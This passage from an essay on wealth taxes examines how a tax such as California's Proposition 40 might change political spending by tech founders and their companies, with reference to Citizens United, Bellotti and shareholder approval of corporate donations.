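In both cases a 2% tax makes the gift 18% smaller than it would have been, and a 5% tax makes it 40% smaller. If all the opponents of Proposition 40 cut their giving by those amounts and its supporters did not, the opponents' ten-to-one advantage would fall to about eight to one or six to one. That would help the tax's supporters, but they would still be far outspent. If fortunes kept growing at 10%, Brin's gift would be larger in ten years than it is now, even under the 5% tax.

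Donors don't have to give a fixed fraction of their wealth, however. Jason Furman's argument that a wealth tax could encourage giving also applies to campaign donations. Before any investment return, a dollar that Brin kept would shrink to 82 cents after ten years of a 2% tax, or to 60 cents at 5%, so giving it to a campaign now would cost him less than it would without the tax.

The tax also gives rich people something new to campaign against. Rogelberg estimated that Brin would owe $13 billion under Proposition 40. For someone certain to owe that much, spending $102 million would pay off on average if it raised the chance of defeating the measure by at least 0.8 percentage points. Brin had reportedly left California in time to avoid the tax, so he may have had other motives, such as discouraging similar taxes elsewhere. A yearly national tax would give the rich a reason to fight it in every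 election, so it might increase their political spending, at least until it had substantially reduced the largest fortunes.

### When the company pays

A founder who controls a company can also have it pay for political spending. Zuckerberg owned 13.5% of Meta, so he bore about $8.8 million of the $65 million it gave, and the other shareholders bore the remaining $56 million. Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic when it gave $40 million, so he bore about $0.8 million, slightly less than he gave personally. If Alphabet had made Brin's $102 million gift, he would have borne about $6 million of it. A wealth tax does not reduce a company's political budget, and it gives a founder who is short of cash a reason to use that budget more.

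Sam Altman and a company he co-founded have both made political donations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Altman gave several Republican members of Congress the legal maximum this year, a few thousand dollars per candidate in each election. The company, Tools for Humanity, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. a week before Trump's inauguration.

The top technology and AI companies also spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, including $26.3 million by Meta and $13.1 million by Alphabet. Only their combined spending exceeds what either Brin or the Brockmans gave to the campaigns described above, but the companies can repeat it every year without any founder selling a share.

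US law does little to stop founders from switching to company money. Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, and those with federal contracts may not fund super PACs in federal races. Otherwise, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* lets companies spend as much as they like on independent campaigning.

An older case, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), is closer to the fight over Proposition 40. Several companies wanted to campaign against a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have allowed a graduated income tax on individuals. State law forbade it, on the view that taxes on individuals did not concern the companies. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Justice Lewis Powell, who also wrote the majority opinion in the Byrum case, reasoned that shareholders could decide whether their company should join a public debate. Justice Byron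 White dissented again, partly because some shareholders would be paying to promote views they did not hold.

Powell's answer works badly at a company whose founder has most of the votes. Meta's other shareholders could propose a limit on political spending, but Zuckerberg could vote it down. They could also sue, arguing that the directors had spent the company's money for his private benefit. That argument would be fairly strong if Meta paid to defeat a tax that only its founder would owe. But Meta could reply that it had its own reasons to oppose the tax, since a committee of its directors had already named California's wealth tax as a threat to stable control of the company. A suit over campaigns about AI regulation would be even harder to win, because such regulation directly affects Meta's business.

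At companies without a controlling founder, directors have more freedom to refuse to spend company money on an executive's political causes. Public Citizen notes that OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activities. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future came from him and his wife, and he and Altman would need the company's agreement to replace such gifts with OpenAI's money. A wealth tax is therefore more likely to reduce the political spending of an executive like Brockman than that of a controlling founder like Zuckerberg.

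In 2026, Meta spent company money to influence AI laws, while Brin spent his own money to fight a tax on billionaires like him. Reputation may partly explain the difference, because a company that campaigned against a billionaire tax could anger its customers and staff. Sledge's account of the midterms suggests that public hostility can restrain political spending, since the AI super PACs retreated from contested races as anger about data centres and jobs grew. But it can also push the money into nonprofits that do not name their donors.

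A more direct limit would require shareholders other than the founder to approve a company's political spending. Britain requires companies to get shareholders' approval for political donations, although a controlling shareholder can usually vote on the question. If an American version excluded the founder's votes, Meta's other shareholders, who bear 86 cents of every dollar it spends, would decide. Courts might reject such a rule as a burden on the company's speech, but its supporters could cite Powell's argument that the shareholders should decide.
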